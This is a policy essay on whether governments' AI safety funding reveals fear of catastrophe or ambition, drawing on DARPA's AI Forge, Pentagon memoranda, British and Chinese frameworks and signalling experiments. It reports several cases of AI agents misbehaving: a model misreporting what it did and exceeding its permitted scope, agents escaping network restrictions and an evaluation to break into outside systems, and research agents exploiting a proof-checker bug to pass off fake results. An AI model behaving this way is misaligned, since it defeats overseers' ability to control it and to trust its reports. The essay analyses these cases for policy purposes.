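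Defenders of alignment research sometimes reply that it improves "aimability", or how readily people can direct a system towards a particular goal, which they distinguish from what the system can do. Ren and colleagues think many such distinctions make no difference to the benchmarks. The dispute hardly matters to an ambitious state, because it wants systems that are both capable and easy to aim.

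### Agents left to work alone

When InstructGPT appeared, a person would typically read each answer before using it. Developers now build agents that take many steps between human checks, and small faults add up. If an agent has a 2% chance of exceeding its authority at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it does so at least once is 18% over ten steps and 87% over a hundred. To lower the hundred-step figure to 10%, its developer would have to cut the chance per step to about 0.1%.

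A supervisor can find most violations by reading an agent's description of its work, but only if the description is honest. Otherwise someone has to check the work itself, which may take as long as doing it. A state that wants to delegate long jobs can therefore use research on control and honesty, even if the worst outcome it can imagine is a ruined project.

OpenAI ran into both problems in September 2026. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In some internal tests, the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous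 version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not publicly identify.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was otherwise better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the job is finished. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still let it push through obstacles. Research that made this easier would have been valuable to OpenAI whatever the company thought about the risk of catastrophe.

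Poor control also interrupted OpenAI's work on later models. Shortly before the decision, an agent had got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped the affected training run. It then paused any training, evaluation or other use of its most capable models that involved outside tools. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, citing the *Washington Post*, said training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards and alignment improvements. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

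None of these reports estimates the cost of the delay. OpenAI plans to keep refining the model and may use the results in later versions of GPT-6, so it hasn't lost everything it spent. Still, better control would have been worth at least part of a flagship launch and however many weeks of training the company loses.

A sceptic could answer that OpenAI imposed these losses on itself. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. An ambitious government with no paying customers might accept a lower one. OpenAI itself tolerated considerable misbehaviour in its previous model, GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute tested that model before its public release, in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. It completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Eastern Eye,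 the model sometimes recognised that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. The institute cautioned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced its behaviour.

A state can tolerate agents that overstep their limits for a while, if it supervises them closely or doesn't mind the damage. But supervision takes effort, and the test results give no reason to think that ability alone will make it unnecessary, since GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing its work but worse at respecting limits.

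### Faster research

The most valuable long task an AI developer could automate is AI research. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that alignment problems may be a "direct bottleneck to capability development", because developers can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research. If they are right, a state that wants to reach superintelligence first should fund alignment for that reason alone.

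The suggestion is one sentence in a list of open research questions, and the report offers no measurement to support it. The main analysis assumes that someone will solve alignment well enough, so it does not examine the suggestion. Elsewhere, though, the report describes a mechanism that would make the suggestion true.

To automate research, a developer gives a group of agents a goal, a large amount of computing power and a program that scores their results. If the agents can't reach the goal in the expected way, they try other things, and some of those will exploit faults in the scoring. Genewein and colleagues recount a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group.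 Some other agents pointed out the cheating and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no way to stop it.

Cheating of this kind would limit what a developer gains from extra computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a developer could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by diverting computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Suppose 1,000 artificial researchers produce 1,000 results a day, a fifth of the results are fake, and the human staff can check 50 a day. The developer then has about 40 results a day that it knows to be genuine, and it would still have about 40 with 20,000 artificial researchers. If it could rely on them not to cheat, it could use the unchecked results as well.

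It's less clear that a state would have to buy *safety* research to get this benefit. Fixing a proof checker is ordinary engineering that a developer would do without thinking about catastrophe. Genewein and colleagues also expect AI to help create and run evaluations, though they consider the general problem unsolved, especially for systems that outperform the people judging them. Nobody knows how much of the remedy will come from alignment research and how much from better software. An analyst could reasonably add something to *a* for faster research, but any figure would be a guess.

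### Obedience and political control

Almost any government would welcome the benefits described so far. Some would also value AI that serves the people in charge against everyone else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that progress in alignment could make it easier to seize power using AGI, meaning future systems that surpass humans in virtually all intellectual work. Someone attempting this would need the system to carry out a long plan reliably. Alignment removes the risk that the system ignores its instructions or pursues goals of its own, either of which would make the plan fail.

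One objection is that AI could be aligned with everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this in principle. A system that took into account the interests of all beings who matter morally would have no outsiders to harm, so the concept of alignment doesn't by itself imply a danger of misuse.

In practice, they say, the techniques work for whoever has access to the model. Human feedback can teach a model one group's preferences as easily as another's. Researchers who can make a model more honest by altering its internal representations can use the same method to make it less honest. A government could also coerce a company's engineers into retraining a system that originally had better aims. Even corrigibility, a system's readiness to accept correction, would help whoever took control of the system.

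Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system shares its masters' present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which it keeps following their goals as those change. They think dynamic alignment carries more risk of misuse. A ruler whose plans shift from month to month would want dynamic alignment. They also admit that their conclusion is speculative, that they examined only a few techniques, and that a capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse might succeed.

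They also write that if governments massively increased funding for alignment research, the increase would face the same tradeoff between misalignment and misuse. A rival that feared domination might therefore worry more about a large alignment budget than a small one, even if it believed the fear behind the budget was genuine.

Weaker versions of political control already exist. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe current alignment methods as a "censor's toolkit" and show how each stage of building a model can be used to suppress information. Their examples from China rely mainly on press reports and other studies.

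| Stage | How a censor can intervene | Computing power needed | Depth of the change | Reported example from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | Remove unwanted material from the text | Very high | Fundamental | Companies filter out "problematic" information and compile keywords to detect it |
| Later training | Reward approved answers and refusals | Moderate to high | Persistent | Developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse |
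| Use | Add hidden instructions or filter the output | Negligible to moderate | Superficial | The model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal |

About half of the prompts that Chinese models must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. China's regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". A foreign analyst who saw only a budget line for AI safety testing could not tell whether the money paid for questions about weapons or about Tiananmen Square.

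Cheap methods of controlling a model's opinions are crude, as Elon Musk's company found with its model Grok. Ball and Hackemann report that changes to Grok's hidden instructions shifted its answers towards Musk's political views. Some of the changes, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also led it to praise Hitler. Anyone who wants precise control would presumably pay for better methods. Ball and Hackemann point out that more accurate filters improve censorship as well as safety.

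Robustness research is harder to classify, because whether it prevents misuse or helps with it depends on who set the model's restrictions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider it a comparatively safe investment, because it makes a model's behaviour more stable without deciding what the behaviour should be. But that stability is also useful to a censor. Ball and Hackemann discuss, without endorsing it, the libertarian view that jailbreaks, prompts which get around a model's restrictions, give people in repressive states a kind of insurance. If robustness research eliminated jailbreaks, those people would lose that insurance.

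There are good reasons not to overstate censorship as a motive for funding research. As Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, a government can ban the models it dislikes, and in liberal democracies courts and constitutions limit what it can demand. They don't call for an end to alignment research, because misaligned systems can do serious harm. China's censors have also managed with existing methods, though more research might give them deeper or finer control.

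### Safeguards an ambitious state would skip

Much of what people call AI safety is preventing a model from doing what someone asks. This helps a state when a criminal or foreign spy is asking, but it gets in the way of the state's own staff. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that companies currently train models to refuse harmful requests even from their designers. An ambitious government would have little use for such refusals in the models it uses itself, and might remove them there while keeping them in the models it offers the public.

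Refusal training is also the kind of safety training that researchers have most clearly found to reduce a model's reasoning ability. The loss may be slight with the best methods, but a state in a close race might not accept even a slight loss for refusals it doesn't need.

Release standards are a larger expense. OpenAI decided not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at complex work, because the model was not controlled well enough. Free Press Journal relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s judgment that misbehaving agents could slow the industry's rapid progress. An ambitious state can avoid such a delay either by paying for research that makes the agents behave or by lowering the standard, which costs nothing until an agent does real damage.

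These objections apply mainly to safeguards in use, though. A state can pay for research on refusals, publish the results and leave the refusals out of its own systems. It loses only the money and the researchers' time. An ambitious state's reluctance to accept restrictions is therefore a weak reason to think it wouldn't fund research on them, particularly if it hopes to deceive a rival.

### Setting the baseline

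An analyst estimating *a* can be most confident about research that helps models follow instructions, because the evidence includes a controlled comparison and years of commercial use. The evidence for the value of keeping agents within bounds is more recent and comes mostly from one company that set its own standard, but the losses were real, and anyone who delegates long tasks could have similar losses for the same reason. The use of AI for political control is documented, though it's uncertain how much more research its users need. The effect of alignment on the speed of AI research is still conjecture. The danger that obedient AGI would let a small group take over is also conjecture, and an analyst can infer little from it about what governments will pay for today.

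An ambitious government might not pay for safety research even if its benefits are well established. OpenAI did the InstructGPT research itself, and it has commercial reasons to pay for keeping its agents under control. If companies will supply what a government wants, *a* could be low even though the research is very useful. The government would need to pay only for work that companies neglect, or that it wants done sooner or under its own direction.

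## What governments say the money is for

The American government says it is paying for this kind of neglected work. In the research guide for AI Forge, DARPA explains that the military's problems with AI "lack immediate commercial payoff", so companies underfund them. That helps an analyst in Beijing estimate *a*, because the government would have this reason to pay even if nobody feared a catastrophe and no rival were watching.

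Official documents may also contain signs of fear. To find them, an analyst has to ask whether an ambitious state could also have written each passage.

### From unpredictable models to wider use

The Trump administration proposed the programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race". AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, reproduces the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The first chapter is about accelerating innovation. It starts with removing regulation and covers interpretability, control and robustness later.

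The US administration argues that researchers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so they can't easily predict what it will do next. This makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and wherever else lives are at stake. The administration says breakthroughs on these problems would let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. It therefore recommended a DARPA programme to work on them, a place for them in the national research plan, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

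A fearful government could also start from the observation that nobody properly understands these systems, but it would probably then ask whether to build or deploy them before anyone does. The plan instead moves directly to the uses that this lack of understanding is delaying. An ambitious state could have written all of it, and the argument gives such a state a sound reason to pay for safety research.

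Counting keywords would not help the analyst much. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", and a search for spending on alignment would also pick up those tests.

### Fifteen challenges

DARPA and its partners drew their research challenges from several sources, chiefly a workshop in January 2026. Eight leading AI companies attended, along with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. The list has three parts, which DARPA calls thrusts, each with five challenges.

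| Thrust | What the five challenges would provide | Why any military would want it | A passage that suggests fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Internal causes of a model's behaviour; causes of failures that develop over many steps; automated explanations; a view of an agent's plans and memory; ways to judge science done by AI | Operators can audit a system and find out why it failed | Automated explanations could become "a vector for deception" |
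| Control | Models that know when to ask for help; records of where components came from; sandboxes; correction during a mission; tests that predict behaviour in the field | Commanders can deploy systems quickly with fewer surprises | An agent's learned goals may diverge from its operators' intent |
| Robustness | Resistance to poisoned training data, to attackers who adapt, to subverted agents in a group, and to attacks on systems that keep learning; credible benchmarks | Systems keep working under enemy attack | An adversary could manipulate groups of agents into "catastrophic failures" |

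Most of the programme falls under the third column. DARPA's hypothesis for AI Forge, stated on its programme page, is that this research can speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. DARPA also offers the companies a way to gain credibility as national-security suppliers. In the launch announcement, the National Science Foundation's Erwin Gianchandani said the programme would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" to benefit national security.

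The passages in the last column, and others like them, are harder to explain as ordinary military engineering. DARPA wants sandboxes strong enough to prevent harm if an automated scientist "exhibits rogue behavior". It wants testers to probe agents for deception and for goals that drift over time, and to estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures as well as average performance. Engineers concerned only with reliability don't usually test equipment for deception. These ideas come largely from research on how people might lose control of advanced AI, and somebody who helped write the guide evidently knew that research and took it seriously.

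Whoever put these dangers on the guide's list may not speak for the state. Companies whose own researchers study the dangers were among the participants who agreed on the list. The guide is good evidence of what the committee knew, but a well-informed committee can work for a government that would give up nothing to avoid a catastrophe.

The same safeguards have more ordinary uses. The sandbox that contains a rogue AI scientist would also stop an agent from leaking secrets when it works with files at several levels of classification. And since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a government hardly needs to expect a catastrophe to want agents that stay within the systems their operators assign them.

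### Safeguards that must not slow the mission

In two of the five control challenges, DARPA asks researchers to design sandboxes that guarantee containment "without degrading mission effectiveness" and tools for correcting an agent mid-task that don't degrade "mission performance". A suspicious analyst could see this as proof that Washington will accept safety only when it doesn't reduce performance.

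This reading of a research goal is too harsh. A frightened government would also prefer safeguards without drawbacks, if only because commanders would be more willing to use them. DARPA also concedes that containment has drawbacks. Approving every action before an agent takes it could cause prohibitive delays, so the guide suggests advance approval only for high-stakes actions, with later checks or statistical audits for the rest.

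A more revealing passage, on robustness, is about continual learning, in which a system keeps changing as it takes in new data during use. This makes earlier test results less reliable, because the system in use is no longer quite the one that passed the tests. DARPA "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make the method secure. A government deeply worried about losing control of AI would presumably have left open whether the benefits outweigh the risks. But the risks DARPA discusses here come mainly from enemies who poison the data, so it may not have been considering a loss of control at all.

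### What the Pentagon told its own commanders

The same month as the workshop, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy with very different priorities. In a memorandum dated 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officers that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. He wrote that they had to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

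Hegseth therefore instructed the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion when buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law. His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing, evaluation and certification policies that slow deployment. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks. Future contracts must allow "any lawful use", and the department is to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications.

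The schedules are hard to reconcile with the idea that research will govern deployment. An AI Forge project runs for twelve months, so if the department adopts each new model within 30 days, it may have adopted several more by the time the project delivers its results. Some of the research could still help, since DARPA wants methods that work across models and better evidence for the officials who certify them. But the memorandum doesn't require commanders to wait for the research.

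This looks like the work of an ambitious state and is probably the best evidence for that view in any of the American documents, but it isn't conclusive. As in the earlier example, a fearful state that thought its rival was probably ambitious would also race, and it would tell its officers to accept the risks of imperfect alignment because it saw no way to avoid them. Hegseth may also have had ordinary malfunctions in mind when he wrote "alignment", in which case the sentence has little to do with catastrophe.

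The Department of War also announced the memorandum publicly, in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, and said the aim was to make the United States the "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". The memorandum therefore may not reveal the department's true beliefs. A government that wanted to deter China or attract contractors might exaggerate its desire for speed, just as another might exaggerate its caution.

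### Control over whom

On 5 June, four days after DARPA announced AI Forge, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires all the AI they adopt to be designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". AI Forge has similar aims, but the memorandum makes them a condition of use.

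Nguyen and Horowitz assess the order for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the order treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". He says the standard requires systems to follow the commander's intent, and agencies to test them before use, monitor them afterwards and be able to cut them off the moment they go wrong. To check this, the agencies will build their own testing facilities instead of relying on a civilian standards body.

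Some of the control the order seeks is over American companies. Nguyen identifies its central demand as a ban on "kill switches", under which no company may disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. The demand stems from a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. An analyst who took "controllable" to mean only "unable to escape human control" would miss part of what the government wants. The order also reduces the number of people who could stop a system that the government uses.

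The order describes the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject as a burden on American AI, but Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks policy for the agencies has changed much less than the rhetoric. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had introduced that memorandum as a strategy for "harnessing the power and managing the risks" of AI (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*).

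If Horowitz is right, an analyst who judged Washington's fear by its wording would have recorded a sharp fall between 2024 and 2026, even though the agencies kept doing much the same things. Horowitz also doubts that anyone will trust this White House to carry out the order's language on accountability. Foreign analysts have even more reason for doubt, because much of the testing will now take place inside the agencies.

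### Forty million dollars

DARPA gave no budget when it launched AI Forge. A later Department of War press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, puts the programme at $40 million, without giving the number of years this covers or how the sponsors divide the cost.

The money will go to universities in small amounts. DARPA's request for information, in June, described projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that handles applications, gives a limit of $1.5 million for each project in the initial cycle. If every project received that much, $40 million would pay for 26 projects, with nothing set aside for administration. The site lists 129 participating institutions and, so far, no active projects. Applicants leave cloud computing out of their main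 cost estimates, so the programme will cost more than these figures suggest.

Other American spending on AI is much larger than AI Forge's $40 million. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, estimates in *AI innovation* that federal funding for AI research has levelled off at around $3.3 billion a year. Even if the government spent all $40 million in one year, AI Forge would be 1.2% of that total. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a programme to speed up science with AI, which is to receive at least 125 times as much as AI Forge. The military has committed over $1.5 billion to that programme across fiscal 2026 and 2027, most of it in the second year, according to MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*.

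These comparisons make it very unlikely that AI Forge is excess spending. A military that is putting $1.5 billion into AI for science and wants the newest models within a month would surely pay $40 million to make them more dependable. Of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists, 11 are military or intelligence bodies, which suggests that the agencies expect to use the results. The comparisons don't prove that Washington is unafraid, because AI Forge is only one of its safety programmes and a young field can absorb only so much money.

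DARPA also regularly funds this kind of work. In February 2026 it launched CLARA, a programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can verify what a system does. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, describes its purpose as high-assurance AI for defence and commercial use. Because DARPA funds work for such reasons, its baseline spending on assurance is likely to be well above zero.

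One of AI Forge's terms is harder to explain by ambition. GovSignals tells universities to release their results under permissive open-source licences, which would let Chinese laboratories use them too. A state interested only in its lead might have kept the results secret, but open licences make it easier for American companies to adopt them, as DARPA wants. The programme also allows only US citizens and permanent residents to lead projects.

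Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?* reports that the president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the National Science Foundation, which runs AI Forge jointly with DARPA, by more than half. Congress may refuse, but an analyst could still fairly cite the request against the claim that the foundation's involvement proves a lasting concern with safety.

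The decisions of October 2026 have so far concerned rules for companies and included no new money for research. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House launched a Super Intelligence Force to carry out its accord with six leading AI developers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. The cost to the state would depend on how strict the standards were, and nobody has written them yet.

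### Britain changes the label

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and he linked the change to the government's plans for economic growth. People could easily mistake the new name for a sign that Britain had stopped worrying about losing control of AI.

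Five months later, the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making advanced systems act as people intend. It started with £15 million from partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the total was about £27 million. So Britain was paying for more alignment research just after giving the institute a name that seemed to suggest a different focus.

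The fund is somewhat better evidence of fear than AI Forge. The fund's stated subject is the behaviour of advanced AI in general, with no military mission, and Britain shares the results with other countries. An ambitious government would get more for its money from a programme designed around its own armed forces.

Britain would still gain something from the Alignment Project. AI companies helped to pay for it, presumably because they can use the research. Britain also has few companies that build the most capable models, so expertise in testing and aligning models built elsewhere gives it influence it would otherwise lack. In 2026 the Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million, which it presented as part of the country's "ambitious plan for AI". That is several times the size of the Alignment Project, but most of the institute's work is on testing, and a government might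 want to know what a foreign model can do for many reasons besides fear.

### China writes down the fear as well

American analysts who did the same exercise with Chinese documents would find a loss of control described more bluntly than in the AI Action Plan. A standards committee under China's internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It lists, among other dangers, future systems that acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to seize power from humans. The committee's second version, published a year later, made preventing a loss of control one of its guiding principles.

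The first version also makes innovation the top priority, and its long list of risks includes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs and disturb social order. A government preoccupied with domestic control could have written most of this. The passage on seizing power is more unusual, but it was easy to include, and the framework has no research budget that would show how much weight Beijing gives it. The Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", which makes the American analysts' work harder.

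Some of the research takes place in state-backed laboratories that also build capable models. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have proposed an "AI-45° Law", which says that development should follow the diagonal on a graph of capability against safety, so that neither gets far ahead of the other. In 2025 the laboratory presented a model, SafeWork-R1, as an application of the idea, and reported large gains on safety tests with no loss of general ability.

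Taken literally, the diagonal would require a laboratory to slow down whenever safety fell behind capability. Of the two states, only the fearful one would accept that. But a laboratory that improves safety and capability together never has to choose whether to slow down, and its results are equally useful to either state.

Chinese military writers make an argument similar to the one in Washington's plan. In defence journals, they have worried that commanders can't rely on systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and have called for more trustworthy AI. Both armed forces therefore have a reason to fund interpretability research that doesn't depend on fear, and both reasons are publicly available for the other side to read.

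### Fear in the language of winning

Some people who do fear severe risks make the case for safety research by arguing that it will help their country lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the United States to prepare for the possibility that AI systems will automate AI research. They recommend managing the risks, developing technology to verify international agreements, and extending the American lead over China, partly to gain time to manage those risks and partly to strengthen the American position in negotiations.

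The argument is coherent, because a country that is far ahead can pause without losing its lead, while one that is barely ahead may feel that it can't. A state could therefore seek a lead out of fear. But from Beijing, seeking a lead to gain time looks the same as seeking one to win.

The recommendations are also limited to measures that have low costs, or clear benefits, even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely. This is sensible advice for a government that doesn't know how likely the risks are, but a government with no fear of them could adopt the same measures at little loss. The better a measure meets this test, the less its adoption can reveal about whether a state is afraid.

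A different defence of the official documents is that their writers may be more frightened than they sound. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, recorded in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), the Republican chairman called American leadership in AI essential to growth and security. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the administration was pushing back against global AI governance at the United Nations and the G7. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, makes technological leadership a national security objective in its own right. In that setting, an official who wanted money for research on rogue AI would be wise to give a different reason first.

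Some evidence suggests that people with different motives support the same programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many contributors write about catastrophic risk from AI. It calls the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. The letter it reproduces from DARPA's programme manager refers to technical hurdles to adopting advanced AI.

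This defence is of little use to the analyst in Beijing. It explains why a fearful government's documents might read like an ambitious one's, which makes talk of dominance weaker evidence of ambition. But an official who cared only about dominance would have written the same words, so the defence provides no positive evidence of fear. Even if the drafters are afraid, they may not make the decisions. Someone who has won funding by promising faster deployment will also be poorly placed to ask for a delay later.

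### How far the words should move an analyst

A rough calculation shows how little the American documents reveal about whether Washington is fearful or ambitious. Suppose, as before, that analysts in Beijing start by putting the probability that Washington is fearful at 30%. They think 80% of fearful governments would publish a research guide with passages like DARPA's on deception and rogue behaviour, compared with 50% of ambitious ones. The guide therefore raises their estimate to about 41%. They also think 40% of fearful governments would issue something like Hegseth's memorandum, compared with 80% of ambitious ones. The memorandum then lowers their estimate to about 26%, slightly below where they started.

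The percentages are invented, and analysts who thought fearful states as likely as ambitious ones to talk of racing would have stopped at 41%. The guide and the memorandum came from the same department within five months of each other, and the calculation treats them as statements by one government with one set of beliefs. But DARPA's researchers may be fearful while the Secretary is not, so analysts would also have to decide which officials matter.

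Stated purposes are a better guide to the baseline, *a*. When the US government says it needs dependable AI for its armed forces, it weakens any claim that its safety spending proves fear. A government that mainly wanted to look frightened would not have mentioned this need. Officials might exaggerate the military benefits to win over Congress, but an analyst who has read these documents cannot reasonably set *a* at zero.

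A series of documents might give some indication of what a government would do if safety and advantage conflicted, though a single document can't. DARPA plans to revise its list of challenges every six months, so the next edition would be due around the end of 2026. If revisions keep the military needs but drop the passages about more capable future systems, analysts will have some reason to think that fear never motivated the sponsors' funding.

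## How rivals read protective spending

A fearful state could spend enough on safety to set itself apart from an ambitious one and still fail to convince its rival. The rival has to notice the spending, recognise it as safety research and accept the expense as evidence of fear. The calculations so far have assumed that the rival does all three.

### What a rival can count

Analysts in Beijing can estimate US research spending fairly easily, because Congress debates research budgets in public and agencies publish their requests. China publishes much less detail about what its ministries and state-backed laboratories spend, so analysts in Washington would struggle to produce a comparable estimate.

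Even complete public accounts would leave out spending by companies, which do much of the research and seldom publish what it costs. The accounts can also overstate how much research a government has added. If the government pays for research that a company was about to do anyway, public spending rises but the amount of research doesn't.

Relabelling has a similar effect. Suppose a transport ministry spends 30 million a year on testing driverless cars, then starts reporting this work as AI safety. The country's reported safety budget rises by 30 million, although its actual spending has not changed.

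Some spending is secret. A government that tests whether models can plan cyberattacks won't want to publish a method that gets them to do it, so the research that worries officials most may be the hardest for a rival to see. Secrecy can also hide military spending, which makes the safety share look larger than it is. A safety budget of 40 million is 4% of a military AI budget of 1 billion, but only about 0.4% if the military is secretly spending another 10 billion.

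Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). Chinese regulators also use it when writing about protecting social order. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, Chinese readers would not have seen the change if their translator used *anquan* for both words.

Suppose a ministry announces a 100 million programme for AI *anquan* with three projects. How much of the programme counts as safety research depends on how safety research is defined.

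| Project | Cost (millions) | Research against loss of control | Alignment, control, interpretability, robustness and dangerous behaviour | *Anquan* in the broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting whether a model conceals its goals | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping a drone's vision system working under attack | 40 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Filtering banned political content from chatbots | 50 | No | No | Yes |
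| Total that counts | | 10 | 50 | 100 |

An analyst can reasonably use any of these definitions but has to use the same one throughout. Suppose the ministry would have spent 95 million of the announced 100 million for its own purposes, so its excess spending is 5 million. An American analyst takes the full 100 million as the budget but counts only research against loss of control in the baseline, which they estimate at 10 million. The analyst will find 90 million of excess spending and report that Beijing is very frightened.

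### Rating a stranger's threat

Because real budgets are hard to interpret, researchers usually use simpler, invented cases to test whether people believe costly signals. In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They all read that Country X and Country Z were disputing territory, and that X had threatened war unless Z withdrew.

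Quek assigned each participant at random to one of the four kinds of cost (sunk, tied hands, installment or reducible) and to one of three amounts. X's signal cost 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". In the sunk-cost version, X had already paid and could not get the money back whatever it did. In the reducible version, X had paid but would recover the full amount if it carried out its threat. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

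| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 | Gain from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

High sunk costs clearly made the threat more believable, and high tied-hands costs did so by a smaller margin. Low costs of either kind did not help. For every kind of cost except reducible costs, low-cost threats were rated slightly less believable than costless ones, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The lower ratings fit Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal that the sender isn't resolved enough to send a stronger one.

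The result for installment costs is weaker than it first appears. The expensive version beat the cheap one, but its advantage over a costless threat was only 0.35 points. If installment costs had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. This matters for safety budgets because promised research funding is an installment cost. Quek suggests that people discount such costs because they lie in the future, and may discount them further if the sender could stop paying.

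Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low, which seems encouraging for a state whose safety spending partly pays for itself. But there is some reason for caution, because average ratings for costless threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how the cost was described, even though a cost of zero is the same whether it is called sunk or reducible. That gap is larger than the whole effect of a high sunk cost.

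Tied hands and reducible costs also have the same payoffs for X in this experiment: X ends up losing 10 if it backs down and nothing if it fights. Participants rated the two signals almost identically at a cost of 2 and at a cost of 10. The reducible signal's rating rose much more with cost, mainly because its costless version was rated so low. Perhaps people who read that X would "get back" nothing thought the threat was empty.

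X recovered its money only by carrying out its threat, while safety research benefits even a state that races. An observer who overlooked this difference might find the spending as credible as Quek's participants found reducible costs, and would then believe the state for a bad reason.

### A signal that senders understand and receivers ignore

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, had people play a signalling game for money, once online and once in a laboratory with participants from MIT. Receivers had to decide whether to give in to a threat, which is harder than rating one on a scale. Senders who were randomly assigned to be more resolved were more likely to pay for a costly signal, as the theory predicts. But receivers gave in about as often without the signal as with it. Even when the threat cost nothing, it deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% at MIT.

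Quek had set the cost so that, in theory, only resolved senders would pay it, and receivers should have treated payment as proof of resolve. The cost was 2 on the same scale from 0 to 10, and a sunk cost of 2 made no difference in the 2017 experiment either. So a signal's cost can be high enough to deter bluffers but too low to convince receivers.

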